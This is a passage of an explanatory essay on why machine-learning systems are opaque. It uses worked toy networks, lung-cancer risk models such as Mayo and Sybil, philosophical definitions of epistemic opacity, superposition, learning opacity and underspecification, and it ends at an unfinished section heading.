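# The opacity of AI calculation and patterns that appear without explanation

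## How a system learns a correlation, and what an observer sees

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use it to estimate cancer risk from scans, and banks use it to judge loan applications. The system finds a pattern linking inputs to outputs, then applies it to new cases by simple arithmetic. In many current systems, nobody can say in ordinary words what the pattern is, not even the engineers. Philosophers and computer scientists call such systems opaque, or "black boxes". In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) describes searches through data that find patterns "that nobody knew, and that we cannot explain".

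The word "opaque" can mislead, because a system's numbers are often open to inspection. Sybil, a system that Mikhael and colleagues published in 2023, estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single chest CT scan. Its model and code are free to download, as *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) notes, so anyone with the skill can print out every number in it and repeat the calculation for a given scan, step by step. Yet in *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2025) write that it is unclear what features Sybil and a similar system have captured from the image. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing for Communications of the ACM, objects to the term "black box" because the calculations can be inspected. Hill calls deep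 learning a "number-crunching white box" and argues that it becomes mysterious only when people try to force its results into familiar concepts. Both descriptions fit, as a very small system can show.

### From examples to a rule

The input is whatever the system receives about one case, such as a scan or a row of a medical record. A feature is a property of the input that enters the calculation as a number, for example a patient's age. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts. The system calculates an output from the features and weights. Engineers call this output a prediction even when it concerns the present, such as whether a tumour is malignant.

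Developers choose the general form of the calculation, and training sets the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes supervised learning in detail. In this method, each training example pairs an input with the right answer, called its label. The system starts with provisional weights and makes predictions for the examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far those predictions are from the labels. A learning algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Afterwards, the developers try the system on a test set of examples held back from training. If it predicts those well, they usually accept it. Otherwise, they change the settings and train again.

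This works even if nobody knows why the features correlate with the labels, as long as they do in the data.

### A score that an observer can read

McQuillan (2017), in *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, explains learning with tumours described by two features, the patient's age and the tumour's length. Suppose that training on such records produced the following score, an invented one with no medical use:

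z = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.1 × length in mm

A 60-year-old with a 20 mm tumour gets 3 points for age and 2 for length, so z = −1. The system converts z into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and zero to one half. For z = −1, p is about 0.27, a 27% probability that the tumour is malignant.

Suppose that, in one step of training, the records show that this tumour was malignant. A common loss for such tasks is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the right answer, here −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. (For a benign tumour it would have been −ln 0.73, or 0.31.) The correction, found by calculus, changes each weight in proportion to the error, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, multiplied by the value of its feature. With a step size of 0.0001, the weight for length rises from 0.1 to about 0.1015 and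 the weight for age from 0.05 to about 0.0544. The system now gives the same patient a probability of 0.33. The next patient's record may move the weights back, and training settles roughly where these changes balance.

An observer can see from the original formula how each input affects the score. Each extra millimetre of length adds 0.1 to the score and multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.11, while each extra year of age adds 0.05 to the score. If a 60-year-old patient asks why the system did not rate the tumour as more likely malignant than benign, a doctor can answer that it would have had to be longer than 30 mm. This is a reason of a sort, which the patient can understand and another doctor can dispute.

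Doctors use scores of this form. *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several, including the Mayo model, which its developers fitted to data from 419 patients evaluated at the Mayo Clinic in the United States in the 1980s. The model uses age, the diameter of the nodule (a small round growth in the lung), smoking, earlier cancer, a spiky outline and a position in the upper lobe. Age has a weight of 0.0391 per year and diameter 0.1274 per millimetre. For a 60-year-old with a 20 mm nodule and none of the other four features, the model gives a probability of cancer of about 13%.

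These weights describe how a formula fits a set of records and are not facts about cancer. A second score in the same review, which its developers fitted to 375 American veterans, has a weight for age of 0.0779 per year, twice the Mayo figure. This presumably doesn't mean that ageing is twice as harmful to veterans. The patients were different, nearly all of them elderly men, and so were the other features in the formula, which includes the time since a patient gave up smoking and leaves out the nodule's outline and position. Changing either the patients or the other features changes the weight for age. The Mayo score also performed worse in a Chinese population than in its own validation group. A standard measure of such scores is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant nodule ranks above a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Du and colleagues report 0.80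 for the validation group and 0.653 for the Chinese population.

Even a weight that held everywhere would not identify a cause. McQuillan points out that the sigmoid is a mathematical convenience, not based on any physical understanding of tumours. More generally, according to *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), people can learn only associations from a trained model unless they bring in further assumptions. In the invented score, the weight of 0.1 for length reflects that longer tumours were more often malignant among patients of the same age. Perhaps malignancy causes the length, because malignant tumours grow fast, but the formula would be the same either way.

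### What a hidden layer takes away

People chose the features in that score, age and length, before training began, but a neural network can form its own. Between its input and output are one or more layers of units called neurons. These layers are called hidden because their values are neither the input nor the output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the sum through a simple threshold-like function. As before, training sets the weights by lowering the loss.

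Take the same two inputs and put two neurons in between, again with invented numbers:

h₁ = max(0, 0.07 × age − 0.11 × length − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, −0.02 × age + 0.13 × length + 0.6)

z = −4 + 0.8 × h₁ + 0.9 × h₂

For the 60-year-old with the 20 mm tumour, h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 2.0, so z is −1 and the probability is 0.27, just as before. The arithmetic is barely harder, but h₁ is a quantity that has no medical name. It rises with age and falls with tumour length, so it is largest in old patients with short tumours. The effect of age is also no longer the same for every patient. For this patient, an extra year raises z by 0.038. If the tumour were 40 mm long, h₁ would be zero, and an extra year would lower z by 0.018.

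With two inputs and two neurons, an observer can still work all this out on paper. A chest scan consists of millions of brightness values, and nobody has picked out lengths or outlines from them beforehand. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a method that many image networks use. A small grid of weights passes over the image, and the network computes a weighted sum for each region. The sums form a new map that serves as a set of features. Ratti compares this with hand-made features in psychiatry, where a psychiatrist may help engineers select a feature such as cortical thickness from a brain image. Other psychiatrists can trace that choice to what their field considers relevant. It is hard to tell how a machine constructed a feature, or whether that feature reflects anything the field cares about. McQuillan mentions an early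 network for handwritten digits whose hidden layer looks like "some kind of condensed barcode".

The same thing happens with lung scans. Radiologists describe a nodule by features such as its shape, margin and consistency, and Zhuang and colleagues drew on a list of 19 such features for their own system. Sybil works without any of them, and its output is not explained in those terms. According to *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026), however, its training rewarded the part of the network that weights some regions of the scan above others for matching regions that experts had marked. The experts therefore influenced where in the scan the calculation concentrates, but did not determine what it measures there.

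A name can also make a feature seem easier to explain than it is. *Personalized Treatment of Head and Neck Cancers* cautions that hand-made image features are not necessarily easier to explain than learned ones. Many of the hand-made features listed in *Radiomics* are texture indices or values produced by mathematical filters, and a doctor may know the name of such an index without knowing what a high value means for the tissue. The doctor can still look up how someone defined the index, but for h₁ there is only the formula.

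A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, repeats this over many layers. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes new numbers for each token from the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The system selects one, adds it to the text and calculates again.

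### Three questions about one prediction

People who ask for an explanation of a prediction often treat three questions as one: what the system computed, why that calculation works, and whether the pattern holds in the world.

What the system computed depends only on the system and its input. The printed numbers record it in full, but in a form of little use to a reader. A shorter account may be more useful, such as a list of the regions of a scan that changed the score most. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, call such an account faithful if it correctly describes what the model relies on.

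A good result on the test set shows that the calculation works, but not what connects it with its success. For the invented score, one can make a sensible guess, since malignant tumours tend to grow. For a quantity without a name, it is hard even to begin guessing. Knowing the history of the weights may not help either. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite a distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training gave its parameters the values they have. A developer could log every correction to a weight and still not know what that weight contributes to a diagnosis.

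To say that the pattern is true of the world can mean that it holds for patients outside the data or, more demandingly, that it matches how the disease arises. Oh and Jin argue that accuracy cannot establish the second, even together with a perfectly faithful account of the model. Accuracy is judged by comparing the model's outputs with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the account with the model, so neither comparison involves the mechanism of the disease. Similarly, a clock tracks the position of the sun very well, and a clockmaker can describe every wheel in it, but nobody could learn from the wheels that the Earth rotates. Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough when the aim is prediction, so a scientist may believe a reliable model's output without a further account of why it is right. They object to inferring a mechanism from that reliability, because a claim about mechanism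 needs independent theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

Sobieski and colleagues replaced nodules in scans with synthetic healthy tissue and compared Sybil's new risk scores with the old ones. Sybil had correctly given one patient with cancer a high score, but nearly all of that score came from the rest of the scan. The nodules, which a radiologist would have cited as evidence, made a net contribution close to zero.

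Their result on age is more tentative. Sybil receives no record of a patient's age, and *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* notes that it requires no clinical data beyond the scan. Yet in two sets of patients, the score that remained after all nodules were removed tended to rise with age. The statistical support is modest (p = 0.05 in one set and 0.027 in the other), and Sobieski and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They infer that Sybil probably picks up age from cues such as bone density. If they are right, the network has reconstructed one of the two features in the invented formula, but nothing in the network labels it as age. It would be computing a quantity that varies with the state of the bones, which would help predict cancer because older people have both thinner bones and more lung cancer. The correlation would be real among these patients, although nobody would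 expect stronger bones to protect anyone from a tumour.

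## What it means to call a calculation opaque

Anyone can download Sybil's weights, so people who call the system opaque cannot mean that somebody is hiding its numbers. They most often cite a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when X does not know at that time "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". "Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge, and a cognitive agent is anything that can know things, such as a person. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is "essentially epistemically opaque to X" if and only if X cannot know all of those elements, "given the nature of X".

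On these definitions, a calculation is opaque only relative to an observer. Ordinary epistemic opacity can also change over time. A doctor who cannot follow a risk score on Monday may follow it on Friday, after a colleague has explained it. Essential opacity does not change in this way, because study and disclosure do not change what kind of being the observer is. It still depends on the observer, though. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that Humphreys considered forms of computer-based science that AI systems could follow and people could not. Because of the word "all" in the definitions, a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. Humphreys leaves it to readers to define partial opacity.

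### Why an observer may not know

Burrell (2016) gives three reasons an observer may not know the elements of a calculation. The owner may keep the system secret. The observer may lack the training to read it, as most patients would if a hospital gave them its code. Or the way machine learning works may not match the way people think. Burrell describes this last reason as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", in a passage quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*.

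Optimisation here means training a model, and each weight that training can adjust is one dimension. A model may have billions of these weights, while a person reasons with a few named quantities at a time. Disclosure can end secrecy, and teaching can give people the technical knowledge they lack, but neither does much about this mismatch in scale.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that even skilled people with full access to a system can lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns an input into an output. Climate modellers lose it when they add kludges, local fixes that make a program work but have no theoretical justification. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the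 results, which exposed coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, on a particular machine and with particular data. A scientist who studied only the algorithm and the code would not discover, for example, that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupted its data.

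According to Creel, having one of these kinds of knowledge does not guarantee having another, and a neural network is an unusual example. Someone with the weights and the input can trace every neuron's response, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense know how the code works. People also know how the learning algorithm adjusts the weights. But they do not know how the learned rule classifies an image correctly, or how much each neuron contributes. The network therefore lacks functional transparency, even for the people who wrote all of its code.

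### Prediction opacity and learning opacity

A trained system can be opaque in two ways. Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns the system uses to reach its outputs. Learning opacity is not understanding how training produced a system with these particular weights. The handbook chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* mentions both, noting that there are too many weights for anyone to monitor directly during training and that it is very hard to tell which patterns the finished model uses.

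Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. Someone who found the invented tumour score on a slip of paper, without the patients' records, would know exactly which pattern it uses but nothing about how its weights arose. Developers could also build a spam filter with a weight for each of a million words, setting each weight by counting how often the word occurs in spam. Anyone could then say where a given weight comes from, but it would be harder to say which words decided the result for a very long message, because thousands of small weights add up.

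Other authors classify opacity differently. Boge, whose terms Greif reports, distinguishes h-opacity from w-opacity, for "how" and "what". Greif explains h-opacity as having no insight into how a model operates, but Boge's own definition concerns how a network changes in response to data, which is learning opacity. A person who understood all of the training but could not follow the finished system would therefore face h-opacity under Greif's explanation but not under Boge's definition. Greif explains w-opacity as having no insight into what a model represents. This is close to prediction opacity but also covers what the model's calculations correspond to in the world. Suppose an observer discovered that Sybil's score depends on the brightness of certain points along the spine. That would remove some of the prediction opacity, but the observer would still have to learn that the brightness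 represents bone density.

Another pair of terms, inference-opacity and training-opacity, matches more closely. A network is training-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspection how the training data led to its weights. It is inference-opaque when they cannot tell why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. These terms concern only what experts cannot find out, so a patient's ignorance does not affect whether they apply. Prediction opacity and learning opacity are more like Humphreys's notion, and can hold for one observer but not another.

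### Four calculations

A bank might give each loan applicant points for income and for years in the same job, subtract 15 for every missed payment, and refuse anyone who scores below 40. If it tells applicants only the decision, the scorecard is opaque to them, because they don't know its rules, but not to the clerk who has a copy. Müller calls this shallow opacity, in which the institution could find out the reasons but simply reports what the system decided. This opacity is not essential, since it would end if a court made the bank publish the scorecard. Even then, if the bank had fitted the points to old loans, applicants might not know why a missed payment loses them 15 points rather than 10, which is a small case of learning opacity.

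A pocket calculator is harder to classify. Someone can type 37 × 48 and read off 1,776 without knowing what the circuits did. If the switching of the circuits counts as an epistemically relevant element, the calculation is opaque to nearly everyone who has used a calculator. It is not opaque if only the steps of the multiplication count, because the user can work through them on paper (37 × 40 is 1,480, 37 × 8 is 296, and the sum is 1,776). Humphreys allows for such differences in mathematical proofs, where one reader treats a step as a necessary part of the argument and another finds it too trivial to mention.

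Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply a similar idea to hardware. A half-adder is a circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who already knows how it works may take its result as justified without going through its inner workings again. Likewise, a very short program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to a person who knows the machine's basic circuits. On this view, prior knowledge lets an observer treat many small steps as one, so the number of steps also depends on the observer.

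A weather simulation is the sort of case Humphreys had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Meteorologists choose the equations, and the main variables stand for things they can name, such as pressure and temperature, but no human can examine every step of the run. Humphreys considers this new, because before the 1940s theoretical science could not automate the route from theory to application in a way that put parts of it beyond human reach. Even if people could check every step by hand, they would not finish in time for the forecast to be useful.

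A scientist can often explain the result of an opaque calculation. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that one can describe a simulation as a physical machine, as a series of computations, or as a series of states of whatever it models. His example is a British climate model, HadCM3, which predicted an average rise in sea level of 0.44 m from 1990 to 2100. An explanation in terms of circuits or single computations is too detailed for anyone to know, but a scientist can know one in terms of the modelled climate, which consists of the starting conditions, the dynamics of the model, and the assurance that the program solves the equations well enough. Beisbart accepts that a scientist with this explanation knows why the model gave 0.44 m. Understanding is more demanding, because it includes being able to say how the figure would change if, for instance, the modellers treated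 clouds differently.

The last case is a language model whose developer has published all 100 billion (10¹¹) of its weights, so neither secrecy nor lack of training prevents an expert from following the calculation. To produce one token, the computer multiplies a number by each weight about once and adds the result to a running sum. That takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, although models that use only part of their weights for each token need fewer. A person doing one operation a second could work through the network with two neurons in 14 seconds, leaving out the sigmoid. At the same speed, and without sleep, one token from the language model would take more than 6,300 years, and an answer of 300 tokens would take about 1.9 million years.

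Ten thousand people could split the work on one token and finish in under eight months, but each would have checked only a ten-thousandth of it, and nobody would know all of the elements. Humphreys sees a parallel with large scientific collaborations, in which no one person understands everything, but he thinks the opacity of computational science has very different sources.

Whether this makes the model essentially opaque depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek consider several readings. Logical impossibility is too strict a standard, because there is no contradiction in a person living for 7,000 years. Metaphysical impossibility would require an account of human nature, and philosophers have disputed such accounts since Aristotle. Physical impossibility would require specifying a physical theory. They settle on a common-sense reading, in which something is impossible for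 people if they cannot do it within their limits of time, space and mental capacity. On that reading, both the language model and the weather simulation are essentially opaque to every human being.

### Would following every step supply the reason?

Creel argues that a person who examined every step of a computation might still not understand how the steps work together, or how much each one contributed to the result. In an earlier book, which Creel quotes, Humphreys wrote that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that the number of steps is a real obstacle but speed is not, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, and a programmer can read the record afterwards. Creel adds that tracing one route from input to output reveals little about the others, and in some programs the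 only route anyone could trace might be the one that ends at once in an error message.

Beisbart makes a similar point with an imaginary super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan knows that a variable v was above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. She may still not see the earlier values as the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. Beisbart counts both abilities as parts of understanding. Susan could repeat the calculation with a changed number, but each run would answer only one "what if" question, and she could collect many such answers without finding anything that connects them.

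A calculation can be too long to follow without being puzzling. Adding up a billion receipts at one a second takes nearly 32 years, yet nobody wonders why the total came out as it did. A very short calculation can still leave its result unexplained. An observer can do all 14 operations of the small network without learning what h₁ has to do with cancer.

A language model's calculation is too long for a person to check in a lifetime, and checking it would not be enough to justify the output. Someone who spent 6,300 years working through the calculation for one token could confirm that the arithmetic was correct. But Beisbart notes that checking a simulation in this way justifies its outcome only if one accepts the model's assumptions. In a weather simulation, these include physical laws supported by independent evidence. In a language model, the weights would have to serve as the assumptions,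 and nobody proposed them as claims about anything.

### Which elements are relevant?

As the pocket calculator showed, whether a process is opaque depends heavily on which of its elements count. If every physical detail counts, the definition seems to make nearly everything opaque. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026), a blog post that applies the notion to language models. The reader didn't know how cars, phones or refrigerators work, and asked whether they are opaque too. Schliesser replied that opacity is relative to the responsible agent. In his version of the definition, a process is opaque if that person cannot survey its steps in good time. Another reader suggested testing instead whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the cause of a failure. A dairy can usually work out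 why a batch of milk spoiled. Schliesser's post suggests that language models do worse on this test, because investigators may establish that an output contributed to a disaster and still not know with confidence which instructions or internal states led to the output.

I would take refrigerators off the list on either proposal, but each changes the definition.

 Humphreys's wording concerns what X knows, whereas these tests concern what a responsible person or an expert could find out.

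The vagueness of "epistemically relevant element" is harder to deal with. Humphreys says only, in a footnote, that relevance depends on the kind of process. Beisbart objects that a kind of process has no relevant elements until somebody investigates it with some aim. Making relevance depend on each observer's interests does not help, because a process would then be transparent to anyone who did not care about it. The size of the elements is also a problem. If the elements of a simulation are large, such as the solution of a set of equations for one moment, they are plainly relevant, but few enough for a scientist to know their results, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The same problem arises for the language model, because anyone can print the output of each layer, and hardly any single addition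 among the 2 × 10¹¹ seems to matter.

Durán and Formanek's refinement fills this gap by treating the process as a justification, an argument that leads from premises to a result. The relevant elements are the steps of the argument, and observers know them if they have access to them and can survey them, meaning check them all in a finite time. A process is opaque to observers who, in Durán and Formanek's words, don't "have access to and can't survey" all of the steps. Either shortcoming should be enough, because Durán and Formanek treat an observer who has full access but cannot check everything as failing to know the steps. Requiring both, as the "and" literally does, would make the language model transparent, since its published weights give everyone access.

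In Beisbart's simpler version of the refined definition, a process of justification is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. This avoids the dilemma about size, because the whole process is too long to check however it is divided. But he finds the definition too narrow, because it describes the problem of verifying that a program solves its equations correctly, and Susan has solved that problem without gaining understanding. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This covers both Susan's case and the number of steps, but the word "opaque" alone then doesn't show which difficulty someone means.

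*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) later examined how well Humphreys's definition fits machine learning. Beisbart collected statements about opacity from working scientists and commentators, who report, for example, that they struggle to predict accurately what a model will do. He then considered whether Humphreys's opacity causes these difficulties, and found that it does for some forms of machine learning, but only as one cause among several. He concludes that "opacity" can either serve as an umbrella term for all the difficulties or be reserved for one that stands out as crucial.

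Another cause he names is the lack of informative higher-level descriptions of machine learning models. Climate scientists have such a description of their simulation from the start, because people wrote the equations before running the program. Researchers have to look for such a description of a neural network after training, and a short one may not exist.

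## Why the calculation does not yield reasons

### Inputs that matter only together

Even when a network has a short description, it may not be the kind of reason people ask for. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2 × h₂

There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
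| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h₁ equals the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ is 1 only when both are on. The output is h₁ minus twice h₂, so it is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 when both are.

Over these four cases, neither input correlates with the output. The output y is 1 in one of the two cases where x₁ is off and in one of the two where x₁ is on, and the same holds for x₂. If the four cases are equally common, knowing only one input doesn't help someone predict y, but knowing both is enough to get it right every time.

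Suppose the inputs stand for two drugs that each cure a disease alone but cancel each other out, and a patient takes only the first drug and recovers. How much x₁ mattered depends on the comparison. It accounts for the whole recovery when compared with taking neither drug, but for none of it when compared with taking both, because the patient takes the first drug either way and recovers by leaving out the second. Averaged over the table, switching x₁ on has no effect, since it raises y by 1 when x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is on. All three answers are correct, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer one. The invented tumour score did not have this problem, because an extra millimetre of length added 0.1 whatever the patient's age.

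Here an observer can drop the question and say "exactly one is on", which is a good account of the network but doesn't divide into a part for x₁ and a part for x₂. With more inputs, such an account becomes much harder to find. Imagine a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 30 inputs are on. There are more than a billion combinations, and if all are equally common, even someone who knows 29 of the inputs can only guess the output. An observer who tested the inputs singly or in pairs would find no correlation with the output. This rule is at least short, but training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a rule that anyone can state so briefly.

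### Several features in one neuron

Many neurons, like the inputs, do not carry separate reasons. Each of them responds to several unrelated things, so an observer cannot read the calculation as a series of statements by finding out what each neuron stands for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

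The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, such as being in French. Each neuron in the layer supplies one dimension. With two neurons, the layer's state is a point on a plane, and each feature is a direction in which the point moves when that feature is present.

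Three features fit on this sheet if their directions are 120° apart:

French text: (1, 0)

mention of a dog: (−0.5, 0.87)

mention of a date: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, one multiplies the point's coordinates by those of the feature's direction and adds the results. The same sum gives the overlap between two directions, which is −0.5 for every pair here. For French and dog it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87, and for dog and date it is 0.25 − 0.75. A French text with neither a dog nor a date therefore gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two wrong readings are called interference. A threshold that turns negative numbers into zero removes them and leaves 1, 0 and 0, so two neurons have stored three features without loss.

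This works only when one feature is present at a time. If a French text mentions a dog, the point lies at (0.5, 0.87), and both features come back at half strength. If all three features are present, the three pushes add up to zero and the layer loses all of them. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, about 99% of the texts that have any of them have only one, so a network that stores rare features in this way seldom makes these errors.

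Sharing neurons causes more difficulty for an observer than for the network. The first neuron has the value 1 for French, −0.5 for a dog and −0.5 for a date. Someone who sees −0.5 there cannot tell a dog from a date, and someone looking for a neuron that responds only to French will not find one. A network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, so the sharing does not mean that training has failed.

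A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Two features could be at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the neuron axes, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, but the features' overlap would be zero, and anyone who knew the directions could recover each feature's value exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions and whether a reader can recover their values, rather than by what single neurons respond to.

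Under superposition, which features can be recovered from a layer also depends on how they are read out. According to Shi and colleagues, recovering every combination of features with weighted sums requires a layer whose width grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. A more laborious method, which searches for the few features that could have produced the observed state, requires a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number. So a layer may hold a feature that a simple readout would miss.

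It is less certain how far this describes large models. Small networks built for the purpose do show superposition, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, takes them as proof only that it occurs "in at least some situations". Large models certainly have enough directions for it. A layer has only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The same paper gives evidence that some of the overlap in language models is meaningful, because related features point in related directions. This evidence comes from a fairly small set of features for which human ratings were available. If the finding holds more widely, the example with French, dogs and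 dates is misleading in treating all overlap as a nuisance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses.

### Weights that have only a history

One could also ask why a trained network's weights have the values they do. The answer may refer only to how the network was trained, whereas a similar question about a formula in physics often has an answer that refers to the world.

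A system with two weights is enough to show this. Let y = a × b × x, and suppose it is trained to output 1 when x is 1. Any two weights whose product is 1 will do. At each step, the correction to a is proportional to the error times b, and the correction to b is proportional to the error times a. If training starts with a = 0.1 and b = 2, then y is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and the correction to a is 20 times the correction to b. With small steps, training ends near a = 0.49 and b = 2.06. If it starts from a = 2 and b = 0.1 instead, the final values are swapped. The task alone therefore cannot explain why a weight ends at 0.49, because the result also depends on the starting values. If both weights start at zero, both corrections are zero and the system never learns.

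Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties of training, and this example has two of them, feedback and sensitivity to the starting weights. Feedback means that each correction depends on the other weights and then changes them, which alters the next corrections. Stein and Raidl compare this with predators and prey, where the number of prey limits how often a predator hunts successfully and each successful hunt reduces that number. They suggest that such loops may be why researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Without such a theory, researchers have to generalise from experiments. These often favour the results researchers hope for, and the assumptions behind the statistical tests rarely hold in practice.

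Stein and Raidl cite a classification task that a network learned with one method of choosing its starting weights but failed to learn with another. In a different experiment, the choice of method changed the error on test data by up to 12%. In one well-understood mechanism, some neurons pass their sum through an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both ends. The correction to a weight is proportional to the slope of this function. For the hyperbolic tangent, a common choice, the slope is 1 in the middle but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, so a neuron that starts with that input learns about a hundred times more slowly. It is debatable whether this dependence on starting weights is sensitivity in the sense of chaos theory. In a standard equation for population growth that Stein and Raidl also discuss, starting at 0.51 instead of 0.52 changes the result after ten steps from 0.996 to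 0.530. The methods for choosing starting weights differ only in the settings of a probability distribution. Stein and Raidl count this as a small change, but it can alter every weight in the network.

The remaining property is sensitivity to the training data, including the order of the examples. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with easy ones such as squares and circles and then switching to more varied rectangles and ellipses. How well the network did on new images depended on when they made the switch. In another experiment, researchers altered a single training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the trained system changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. This change was adversarial, meaning it was designed to do damage, so an accidental blemish would presumably do much less.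 Still, the result shows that looking through the training images is not a reliable way to predict what a network will learn from them.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible", because a system without these properties would no longer learn the way neural networks do. The word "may" is needed, because a system that learns from data must depend on the data but need not be opaque for that reason. The word-counting spam filter gets different weights from different e-mails, and anyone can work out the difference. Feedback does not always prevent analysis either. In the example with two weights, a² − b² stays almost constant during training if the steps are small. Anyone can use this and the condition that a × b = 1 to calculate the final weights without running the training.

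The claim is most convincing for the exact weights of a large network, which nobody knows how to obtain except by training it. It is weaker for broader questions, such as whether training will succeed at all. Stein and Raidl themselves think coarser descriptions might help. Biologists can write equations for whole populations of predators and prey, though not for each animal.

Even if learning opacity were permanent, prediction opacity would not have to be, since either can occur without the other.

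### Many systems that fit the same data

Training settles on one of many possible sets of weights, and often the others would have done the same thing. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs, and ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. An observer therefore cannot tell whether two networks have learned the same pattern by comparing their weights one by one.

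In other cases, two systems agree on all the available data but disagree elsewhere. The data then do not determine which pattern a system has learned, a situation called underspecification. Suppose no patient in the records took both drugs. Then h₂ is zero for every patient, so its weight of −2 in the formula for y makes no difference. With a weight of −1, the network would output 1 whenever at least one drug was taken, and it would fit the records just as well. Training could not correct the weight, because the correction is proportional to h₂. As long as h₂ stays at zero for these patients, the weight keeps its starting value, which is set at random before training. The prediction for the first patient to take both drugs would then depend on that random value.

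Adding patients who took both drugs settles that question but leaves others open. Here is another network:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The new network gives the same output as the original in all four cases. If a patient takes half a dose of each drug, x₁ and x₂ are both 0.5. In the original network, h₁ is then 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1, but the new network outputs 0. The original's output depends on how close the total dose is to one, while the new network's depends on how much the two doses differ. A doctor who asked why the treatment works would get incompatible reasons from the two networks, even though both were correct in all four cases.

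Neither network is opaque, since anyone can read the formulas and see where they differ. But a hospital cannot tell from the records and a perfect test result which of the two it is using. To find out, someone has to examine the calculation or try inputs unlike those in the records, and it is hard to know which inputs to try in a network with billions of weights.

### The cost of finding a short explanation

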